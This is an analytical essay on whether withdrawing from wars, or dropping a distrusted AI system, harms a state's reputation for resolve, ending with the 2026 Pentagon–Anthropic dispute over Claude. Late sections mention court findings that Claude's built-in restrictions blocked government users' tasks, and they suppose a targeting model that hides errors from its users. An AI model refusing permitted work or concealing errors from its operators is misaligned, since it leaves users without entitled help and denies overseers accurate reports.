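Bin Laden's private papers, in which he had no recruits to impress, suggest that he meant it. Nelly Lahoud studied nearly 6,000 pages that American forces took from his house in Pakistan in 2011. She told CBS News (*Documents reveal bin Laden's bid for American support*) that he expected the attacks of 11 September 2001 to set off protests like those against the Vietnam War, and expected the protesters to make their government withdraw from Muslim countries. An Associated Press report, which ProPublica relayed, said he had also calculated that he would have to kill thousands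 of Americans to drive the United States out of the Arab world. However, the letters that CBS News dates are from 2005 and 2010, so he may have made his earlier reasoning look more coherent in hindsight.

Bin Laden's figure of thousands was far higher than the losses after which the United States had left Somalia (eighteen men in one battle) and Lebanon (241 in one bombing). If he had thought Americans would withdraw from any conflict that easily, a few hundred deaths should have seemed enough. He apparently understood that they cared more about the Arab world than about Somalia and would bear more deaths for it, but he still misjudged them badly. A Gallup poll in October 2001 found that 88% of Americans approved of the military action in Afghanistan, and in 2010 he was still complaining that few Americans had died there compared with Vietnam.

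It is less clear that staying in Somalia would have changed bin Laden's mind, because he took encouragement from long wars as well as short ones. The protests he hoped to repeat had come during the Vietnam War, in which the United States fought for years and lost more than 58,000 people. He also told ABC that the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan proved a ragged army of dedicated Muslims could beat a superpower, and the Soviet Union had fought there for nine years. He said he and his followers had been preparing for another long struggle of that kind in Somalia, so keeping troops in Mogadishu to impress people like him might have given him the war he wanted.

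Bin Laden's hostility had other causes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Al Qaeda*, he was already determined in the early 1990s to get foreign troops out of Saudi Arabia. The 9/11 Commission traces his calls for attacks on the United States to 1992, the year before the battle in Mogadishu, and lists sanctions on Iraq and American support for Israel among his grievances. The American withdrawal from Somalia can't have given him his aim, but it may have made him more confident of achieving it.

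Even a small increase in that confidence could matter, so a supporter of the credibility argument need not show that a withdrawal made an attack likely. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. If leaving Somalia raised the chance of such an attack by five percentage points, the expected loss would be about 150 lives, far more than the eighteen lost in Mogadishu, even without counting the wars that followed. The five-point figure is invented, and the calculation supports staying only if staying would have kept the chance down, which bin Laden's own remarks make doubtful.

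### Israel's exit from Lebanon

Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and completed its withdrawal from the south on 24 May 2000. Two days later Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, gave a victory speech in the border town of Bint Jbeil. *'Spider web' theory unravels* (Ben Shabbat, 2024) quotes him as saying that Israel, despite its nuclear weapons and aircraft, was "weaker than a spider's web" and that its society was war-weary. *Hizbullah at the Crossroads* (Kurz, 2000) notes that he also threatened the people of northern Israel.

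Many Palestinians drew a similar lesson. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Joint Palestinian-Israeli Public Opinion Poll* (2000) surveyed 1,259 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza at the end of July. Fifty-seven percent thought violent confrontations would win them more than negotiations would, and around 60% supported such confrontations if no agreement came in the next few months. The Jerusalem Post's *Hizbullah inspires 63 percent of Palestinians* reports that 65% favoured copying Hezbollah's methods and 27% opposed it.

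The poll of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza is better evidence about onlookers than most of the archives provide. They had watched Israel leave Lebanon after Hezbollah's campaign, and they applied what they saw to their own dispute with Israel. The second intifada, a violent uprising against Israel, began two months after the poll.

Yet the poll came days after the Camp David summit between Israel and the Palestinians had failed, and there is no matching figure from before the withdrawal. According to the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, the share of Palestinians who expected the peace process to lead to a permanent settlement fell from 44% in 1996 to 24% in 2000, and this loss of confidence dramatically affected support for violence. Nasrallah had also linked the negotiations to violence before Israel withdrew. In January 2000 he told The Christian Science Monitor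 (*Hizbullah's stance*) that Israel was humiliating the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, in the negotiations, and that this would make future Palestinian resistance more violent.

Palestinian leaders also did not act on the lesson right away. Senior officials had threatened to "apply the lessons of Lebanon" if the talks failed. On 7 August 2000, Carmon and Dankowitz (2000) wrote in *Camp David and the Prospects for a Final Settlement, Part II* that these threats had so far been empty. They attributed the restraint to fear of losing American support, Israel's open preparations for a massive use of force, and a belief that further talks could win more concessions. Press would recognise the first two as calculations about present power and interests. The fighting started at the end of September, after the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon visited the Jerusalem holy site that Jews call the Temple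 Mount and Muslims the Noble Sanctuary.

Palestinian organisations also disagreed about what Lebanon had taught them. Officials of the PLO, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad all praised the withdrawal as a symbol on a television programme marking a later anniversary, but they differed on whether Hezbollah's methods suited their own situation, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Hezbollah celebrates the 25th of May in the street, on the air and online*. This is roughly what one would expect of a belief that served morale and recruitment as well as planning.

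After the withdrawal, Hezbollah itself captured three Israeli soldiers on the border in October 2000 and two more in July 2006. Israel answered the 2006 raid with a month of war, and Nasrallah said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what would follow. He had evidently underestimated Israel, probably in part because of the withdrawal. But when he explained in 2000 why Israel was weak, he cited a society tired of war, and the long occupation had done much to tire it. If Israel had left earlier, he would have had less weariness to cite.

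### What foreigners thought after Kabul

Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021, while American troops were still leaving. RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021) reports that Chinese state media spoke of a "heavy blow" to American credibility. Representative Michael Waltz later asked why China or Russia should think Joe Biden wouldn't abandon Taiwan or Ukraine too. Neither statement shows what foreign governments believed, because Chinese state media had an interest in making Taiwan doubt the United States and Waltz belonged to the opposition party.

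Early in 2022, D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko surveyed the public in the United States, South Korea and China for *Remember Kabul?*, an article in Contemporary Security Policy. They reminded only some participants of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. Some of this group also read that the withdrawal might let the United States move military capabilities to East Asia. Participants then judged how far the United States would support its allies, including South Korea in an imagined conflict with China.

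The results, which Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023) summarises, differed by country:

| Participants | After a reminder of the withdrawal | After reading that forces might move to East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Expected foreigners to have slightly less confidence in American support | Not the main test for this group |
| South Koreans and Chinese | No detectable change in their confidence | More confident in American promises |

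The Americans expected damage that the South Koreans and Chinese did not report. This gap is close to a measure of what Tang called the cult of reputation, though in the public rather than in leaders. The gain in confidence also varied, and it was too small to be statistically reliable when South Koreans judged the American commitment to South Korea in a conflict within the next ten years. That may be the question a South Korean government cares about most.

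The design probably understates any harm. Kabul had been on television around the world a few months earlier, so participants who got no reminder still remembered it. If the withdrawal had already lowered everyone's confidence, reminding half of them would make little difference. Good Authority adds that Afghanistan was not a treaty ally, so people in Taiwan or Ukraine, which also lack an American defence treaty, might have answered differently from South Koreans, whose country has one.

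*Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) avoids the problem of reminders by using interviews that Gallup happened to be conducting in 24 countries when Kabul fell on 15 August. It compares people interviewed just before that date with people interviewed just after, using the 17,258 who answered within thirty days of it. The comparison adjusts for country, existing trends, and each participant's age, sex and education. Approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points. It had risen by 12 points when Biden replaced Donald Trump that January, so the fall in approval reversed a little over a third of that gain. Approval of Russia's and China's leaders did not rise.

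This is good evidence that the fall of Kabul hurt America's image, but weaker evidence about its reputation for resolve. Gallup asked whether people approved of the "job performance" of America's leaders. Someone horrified by the scenes at Kabul airport could say no and still be certain that the United States would defend Japan. The 24 countries also included only three members of NATO (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) and none of America's treaty allies in East Asia.

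Allied governments had worries about the United States before it withdrew from Afghanistan. Durkalec (2022), in *Deterrence Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from Afghanistan*, traced European doubts to earlier causes, and Krebs and Spindel mention Barack Obama's "pivot to Asia" and Trump's remarks about NATO. Local partners such as militias may have been more sensitive to the withdrawal, since they had most in common with the Afghans. According to the Middle East Institute's *America's reputation and local actors' trust vacuum*, the withdrawal alone might hardly affect them but would do harm combined with other American decisions since 2019.

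### Weak will, poor skill or forces freed

People who watch a state leave a war can draw at least three different lessons, and the credibility argument usually mentions only one.

| Lesson | What observers expect next time | What another year of a failing war does |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolve | The state will give up when fighting becomes painful | Helps only if a later exit looks more determined |
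| Poor competence | The state will fight badly, however willing it is | Adds another year of failure |
| Forces freed | The state can do more where it cares more | Delays the benefit |

Montgomery (2021), in *Credibility Controversies*, thinks the withdrawal from Afghanistan did little harm to the American reputation for resolve, because the United States had fought there for nearly two decades and refused to admit defeat. He worries more about its reputation for competence, because the Americans could not build an Afghan army that would fight, could not beat a much weaker enemy and struggled to get their own people out. Duck of Minerva makes a similar distinction about Biden, who had campaigned on leaving Afghanistan and then left, so foreigners might think that he keeps his word but manages poorly.

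Montgomery argues that Afghanistan is relevant to how the American military would fight China, although a war against guerrillas may seem a poor guide. American officials like to cite combat experience as an advantage over China, and much of that experience came from Afghanistan. If they want credit for it, observers are entitled to look at the results. George Ball had feared that the war in Vietnam would do similar damage to America's reputation for competence. A government that looks incompetent has to show that it can do something well, and it doesn't show this by refusing to leave, as hawks usually propose.

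The third lesson is the one that made Kim, Byun and Ko's participants more confident, and Krebs and Spindel found that European governments drew it after Vietnam. But it applies only if forces actually move. Montgomery points out that few American troops were left in Afghanistan by 2021, so bringing them home freed little for Asia. Washington also planned to keep watching and striking terrorists there from a distance, which would tie up aircraft and perhaps a carrier in the Arabian Sea. The participants had read that capabilities might shift to their region, whereas governments can check whether they did.

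A Chinese general might draw all three lessons at once, concluding that the Americans are patient, clumsy and about to send more ships to the Pacific. It isn't obvious whether this should make him more or less inclined to attack Taiwan.

### Did Kabul encourage the invasion of Ukraine?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, six months after Kabul fell. Senator Roger Wicker later wrote that Vladimir Putin "decided the American star was fading, and he felt confident to attack Ukraine", a passage that Myrick and Marble quote. According to Defense Priorities' *No, Afghanistan did not hurt US credibility*, some analysts agreed, reportedly including Biden's intelligence briefers.

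Some Russian statements support them. Myrick and Marble cite a report that Russian officials "openly reveled" in criticising the withdrawal. Within days, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper Izvestia that a similar fate awaited Ukrainians who relied on the United States. He was one of the people closest to Putin, and he applied the lesson to the country that Russia later attacked. But he was speaking in public, partly to discourage Ukrainians, so his remark has the same weakness as bin Laden's speeches, without private papers to back it up.

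Other facts count against giving the fall of Kabul much weight in Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when the United States still had tens of thousands of troops in Afghanistan. It massed a large force near Ukraine's border in March and April 2021, before Kabul fell, and in July Putin published a long essay denying that Ukrainians and Russians were separate peoples. In December Biden said publicly that sending American troops to fight in Ukraine was not on the table, so Putin did not need to infer from Afghanistan whether they would fight there.

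A supporter of Wicker's view can answer that Putin also had to guess how hard the United States would push back with sanctions and weapons, and that the withdrawal from Kabul may have led him to expect a weak response. This most plausible version of the claim is about competence and staying power more than willingness to fight, and it would make the withdrawal one of several reasons for Putin's confidence. Historians can't tell how large a reason it was until they can read what he said to his advisers that winter.

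Defense Priorities answers that American allies wanted American protection more after the withdrawal, and it cites Sweden and Finland, which applied to join NATO in 2022. But they applied because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Their applications show that they still thought American protection worth having, but not that the withdrawal had no effect on Russia, since frightened neighbours would have wanted protection either way.

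### What staying longer would have done

A government deciding whether to leave a war has to compare the damage from leaving now (*D1* in the earlier decision rule) with the damage from leaving later (*D2*). What happens after a withdrawal is, at most, evidence of the damage from leaving when the state did. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same state had left the same war two years later.

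Myrick and Marble say that their before-and-after comparison of Gallup data measured the fall of Kabul against a situation in which the United States was still in Afghanistan and still planning to leave. They also could not separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of the enormous news coverage it received. So the drop of 4.7 points may mostly reflect how badly the exit went. A calmer exit in 2021 might have done less harm, and two more years of fighting might not have reduced the harm if the exit in 2023 had been equally chaotic.

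Staying would also have broken the agreement that Trump's government signed with the Taliban in February 2020, under which the Taliban largely stopped attacking American troops in return for a promise that the troops would leave. If Biden had broken that promise, the attacks would probably have resumed. Foreign governments would then have seen him keep fighting and break his country's word, and it is unclear which they would have held against him more.

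Comparing different wars doesn't solve the problem. The United States left Somalia within months of its worst battle there and left Vietnam after years of heavy fighting, but the two wars differed in their stakes, their enemies and the number of people watching. Bin Laden drew encouragement from both withdrawals, which suggests that staying longer does little to protect a state's reputation. But he was looking for reasons to be hopeful, and he had no cause to dwell on wars that might have discouraged him, such as the American victory over Iraq in 1991.

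The invasion of Ukraine shows how freely people can speculate about what would have happened if a state had kept fighting. If American troops had still been fighting the Taliban in February 2022, critics could have said that Putin invaded because the United States was tied down in Afghanistan. Research on hegemons distracted by war would have given them some support.

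## Whether fear of looking weak would keep a distrusted AI system in use

None of the research described so far examined whether a government would keep using an AI system it distrusts because dropping it would look weak. An experiment on the question would be easy to design. Researchers could tell participants that a country at war has switched off the AI system that helps it choose targets, and vary the reason given (a fault, a quarrel with the supplier, or none). They could then ask separately how willing and how able the country now seems to fight. Comparing the answers with those of a group that read nothing about a switch-off would show whether the decision had harmed either impression.

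The closest real case is a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk, then reportedly kept using its model for about seven months in the war with Iran.

### The quarrel over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

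The Pentagon's main argument was about control. A senior defence official told Manson and Eastland, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He also said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the limits. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026) reports that officials also said the limits were unnecessary, because the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans by the military and the Pentagon's own policies restricted fully autonomous weapons. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI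 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't plan with confidence if the supplier of a vital system keeps a say over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court the company also said it could not do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The California court found that the government had not rebutted this.

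On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same afternoon and allowed up to six months for the changeover. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon made it public on 5 March.

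The courts then disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the label issued under the first law. She found that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label issued under the second. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it thought essential, rather than because of the company's support for AI regulation.

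Lin's order describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Both courts could be right about the facts, since a refusal can be an honest mistake and still inconvenience the person who needed an answer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three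 major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Why the Pentagon went on using it

The military used Claude in the opening attack on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, and kept using it afterwards. Hegseth's six months ran out in late August. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

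The people quoted on the delay mostly talked about dependence on Claude. Manson and Eastland wrote in March that until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The software company Palantir had built it into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite pictures and drone footage, then fed these to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Much of this could not easily be moved to a different model. The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* notes that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's code. Sources had told Defense One, a news site, that a replacement would take three months or more. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University,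 told the BBC that the slow removal showed "these things are not just plug and play". A former senior official recalled some concern in the government about moving to OpenAI's tools and others.

None of these people said that the Pentagon had kept Claude to avoid looking weak to Iran or China. That is only modest evidence that nobody had this concern. Officials who worried about this might not tell a reporter, and most of the sources were discussing software because the reporters had asked about it.

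Dependence may not explain the whole delay. The Pentagon was still bargaining at first. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed his determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The litigation may also have added to the delay. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, though she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Ten days after the appeals court ruled in its favor, the Pentagon confirmed the end of its use of the system. The BBC said the reason for the delay was unclear. None of these explanations involves the country's reputation abroad.

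Hegseth had publicly promised that the military would use Claude for "no more than six months", and had called his decision final. The Pentagon overran that deadline by about a month, during a war. It would have met the deadline if it had put looking firm above everything else, so the delay suggests that it needed the system more than it minded being late.

### A break announced as firmness

Trump and Hegseth boasted about giving up Claude, a system that American forces relied on. If the credibility argument carried over neatly from wars to software, they should have found this embarrassing. Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it," on the eve of a war in which the military would use it heavily. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver". Both portrayed keeping Claude on Anthropic's terms as the weak course.

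The chain-store model helps to explain this. The Pentagon buys from many AI companies, so each supplier that asks for a limit on use resembles a challenger, and giving way to one might encourage the rest to ask. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over his department. Getting rid of Anthropic was therefore equivalent to fighting a challenger. It seems to have had some of the intended effect, because trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. But this was a reputation among American companies, and nothing in the theory implies that a foreign general could predict a government's behavior in a crisis from its toughness with contractors.

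The two courts disagree about whether the government wanted that effect. Lin thought it did, and argued that it otherwise made little sense to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun. She also thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company in public. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead invoked a rarely used law. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's explanation that it could not do without a particular contract term. But even a buyer that sincerely needs a term benefits from being known to insist on it, so concern for reputation may have played some part whichever court is right.

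The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. Anthropic had pointed out that it was odd for the Pentagon to call the company a danger to national security while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

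The administration also did not keep up a single firm line, so a foreign government would have had a hard time judging American resolve from its conduct. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Michael wrote that the company was still a designated risk, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). At the end of that month Trump met Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great" and "fantastic". On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it was using Claude for anything else.

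### How weak the parallel is

A distrusted AI system is one that its user has come to see as unreliable, unsafe or outside the user's control. The Pentagon's complaint fits at most the last of these, and it was mostly about the supplier. Nobody had caught Claude deceiving its operators or choosing the wrong targets. Before March the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic, and at the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The government later conceded in Lin's court that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

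Two of the appeals judges came closer to distrusting the AI itself. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions would also apply to the models the Pentagon bought instead. Anthropic said its own product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the right to decide that for itself. We would expect the reverse if the dispute were about the buyer's distrust of the AI.

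The case is therefore good evidence that a military can take months to remove an AI system its leaders have loudly rejected, but weak evidence of how a government would respond if it discovered mid-war that its own targeting model had been hiding errors from its users. That government could not describe the removal as standing up to an arrogant supplier. The officials who had approved the model would have reasons to keep quiet, and changing suppliers would not help if rival models had the same flaw.

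### The four steps without a battlefield

The harder case has to be judged almost entirely on the argument itself. The credibility argument would give a state at war a reason to keep a distrusted AI system only if removing the system set off all four steps.

Dropping an AI system can make a government look weak only if observers notice. Everybody sees an army leave a country, but a government can replace software without telling anyone. Even in the very public quarrel over Claude, the Pentagon did not disclose that it had stopped using the system until the BBC asked. To take invented figures, suppose an adversary has a 40% chance of learning that a system has been dropped, and one in four adversaries who learn of it take it as a sign of low resolve. The chance that an adversary draws that conclusion is then 10%. For a withdrawal from a war, which nobody can miss, the same one-in-four rate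 would make it 25%.

Observers who notice that a state has stopped using an AI system have an obvious situational explanation, which is that the system didn't work. They may conclude that the state has lost a capability, or that it was careless to buy the system, without thinking any less of its will to fight. They could plausibly infer low resolve in one case. If the state drops a targeting system because it has killed civilians by mistake, an adversary might decide that the state is squeamish and hide its forces among civilians in the next war. Pfundstein Chamberlain counts willingness to use violence as part of resolve, so on her account this would damage the state's reputation for resolve. But the damage would come from the state's dislike of killing civilians, which it would presumably reveal in other ways too.

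Allies may well be pleased if the United States stops using an AI system it distrusts. According to the BBC, some of them use Maven to share intelligence with the United States. An ally that passes secrets through a system, or acts on its output, has more to fear from a hidden fault than from a few months of slower analysis. In the 1950s, several allies similarly worried more about American firmness over Taiwan than about American concessions.

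The second step, applying the lesson to other disputes, looks even less likely. Sartori's model implies that reputations form when one dispute resembles the next, and cancelled software doesn't much resemble a threat to an island or a border. The lesson that carries over most naturally is technical, since a rival that hears of a flaw in one American AI model will wonder whether the others share the flaw and may try to exploit it.

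Replacing a distrusted AI system carries a danger that has little to do with resolve. While a military is changing systems, it may analyse intelligence more slowly or miss targets, and an enemy that knows this has a reason to attack before the replacement is working. Press would expect an enemy to make this calculation. The danger gives the government a good reason to hide the fault and to have the new system running before it turns off the old one, but not to keep trusting the old one. The military can leave the suspect system connected, so that nothing appears to have changed, while its officers disregard the output.

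Such secrecy has limits, because contractors, soldiers and allies know which tools they use. In March 2026, reporters learned within days that the military was still using Claude. One of the laws Hegseth invoked also requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees. A government that hides a serious fault from its enemy may also end up hiding it from the people meant to hold it to account, leaving nobody outside the military able to press for a repair.

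The fourth step is to judge whether removal would do more damage than continued use, and the case for removal is stronger for AI than for war. Under the earlier decision rule, the chance of rescuing a losing war counted as some reason to stay, because an army that has gone home can't win it. Engineers can repair an AI model while it is switched off. According to the evidence in Lin's court, a deployed version of Claude never changes, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A military can therefore withdraw one version and install its successor later, with no lost territory to recapture.

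A government also doesn't have to stop using an AI system completely. Michael said in March that the Pentagon used Claude to summarise documents and improve logistics, among other things. A government that distrusts a model's judgement about targets could stop using it for targeting and keep using it for summaries, if a bad summary would do little harm. Leaders of a failing war seldom have such a convenient way to withdraw partially.

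However, doing without the system also has real disadvantages, which were evidently large in the Pentagon's case. If a model makes dangerous mistakes but troops would lack vital information without it, commanders may reasonably keep it for a while under closer supervision. Officials should defend that decision as an operational judgement about two kinds of harm, because an appeal to reputation would make it harder to question when a replacement arrives.

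### When the fear could bind

Fear of looking weak might keep a distrusted AI system running in some cases, most clearly when the system carries out an announced threat. Suppose a government has told its enemies that an AI system will retaliate automatically against any attack. The system is a commitment device, which holds its owner to a course the owner might later want to abandon. It takes away an irresolute defender's choice to yield, and a challenger that knows this will hold back.

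Turning off the machine restores the defender's choice, and if the challenger finds out, it may attack. The challenger doesn't need to infer anything about the defender's character, because the threat is gone. The defender mainly loses credibility and only secondarily reputation, though other governments might also conclude that it abandons its commitments once they become dangerous.

Even so, the government should not necessarily leave the system on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it lowers the chance of an attack from 2% a year to 1%, and that a mistaken retaliation would start a war as bad as the attack. The system is then worth having only if its chance of a mistaken retaliation is below 1% a year. If officials had put that chance at 0.1% and a newly discovered fault raises their estimate to 3%, they should now expect the system to cause three times as much harm as it prevents.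 Whenever the two wars are equally bad, the system is worth keeping only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than its chance of a mistaken retaliation, so deterrence justifies it less as the government's distrust grows.

The government could also quietly put a person back in control of the decision, or strengthen another means of retaliation before switching the system off. The Soviet Union avoided the problem, intentionally or not, by keeping its system secret from the United States. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviets built this partly automatic system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s, with a small crew in a bunker who could launch a strike if the country's leaders were dead. A secret system can't deter anybody, so Soviet leaders could have shut Perimeter down without weakening any threat they had made.

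A state might argue instead that continued use is a costly signal, an action that shows resolve because an irresolute state would not accept the risks. Relying in wartime on software that your own officers distrust is certainly risky. But observers will give a state credit for this only if they know about the distrust, so the government would have to publicise a fault it ought to hide. Even then, observers might attribute the continued use to recklessness or a lack of alternatives.

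Fear of looking weak could also keep a distrusted system in use if it has become a public symbol of a race with a rival. A president who has held up a model as proof that his country leads China would find it awkward to withdraw it. Withdrawal would hurt the country's technical standing more than its reputation for resolve, unless the rival had demanded it. Then removal would look like yielding, even if the government had its own good reasons, and other rivals might learn that demands work. The same would be true if the rival had caused the system's problems by sabotage. Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military suggests that a concession becomes much harder once somebody has publicly asked for it.

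Leaders do talk about AI in terms of resolve. Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The remark is evidence of how he wanted to sound, and it was about AI development in general. At almost the same time, the Pentagon was finishing its removal of one of the world's most capable models. A country can evidently refuse to slow AI development and still drop a particular system, as long as it has others.

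The lack of a substitute is therefore an important condition, although its first effect is to make the military dependent on the system. The Pentagon stopped using Claude after signing contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Without an alternative, removing Claude might have forced it to cut back operations against Iran, and an adversary would have seen the cutback even if it never learned the cause. Fear of looking weak would then have reinforced the practical need to keep the system. The government's concession in Lin's court makes this more plausible. If every leading model is equally opaque, a serious fault discovered in one may cast doubt on all of them, and buying from another company won't restore confidence.

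The leader's character matters too, but its effect is hard to predict. A high self-monitor will want to do whatever looks strong, and what looks strong depends on who can be blamed. Trump and Hegseth had a supplier to blame, so breaking with it could look tough. A leader who had commissioned a state-built system, named it in speeches and promised that it would win the war could blame only himself, and he might keep using it long after his generals had stopped trusting it. Sarah Croco found that voters spare leaders who inherit a bad war, which suggests that his successor would find it much easier to switch the system off.
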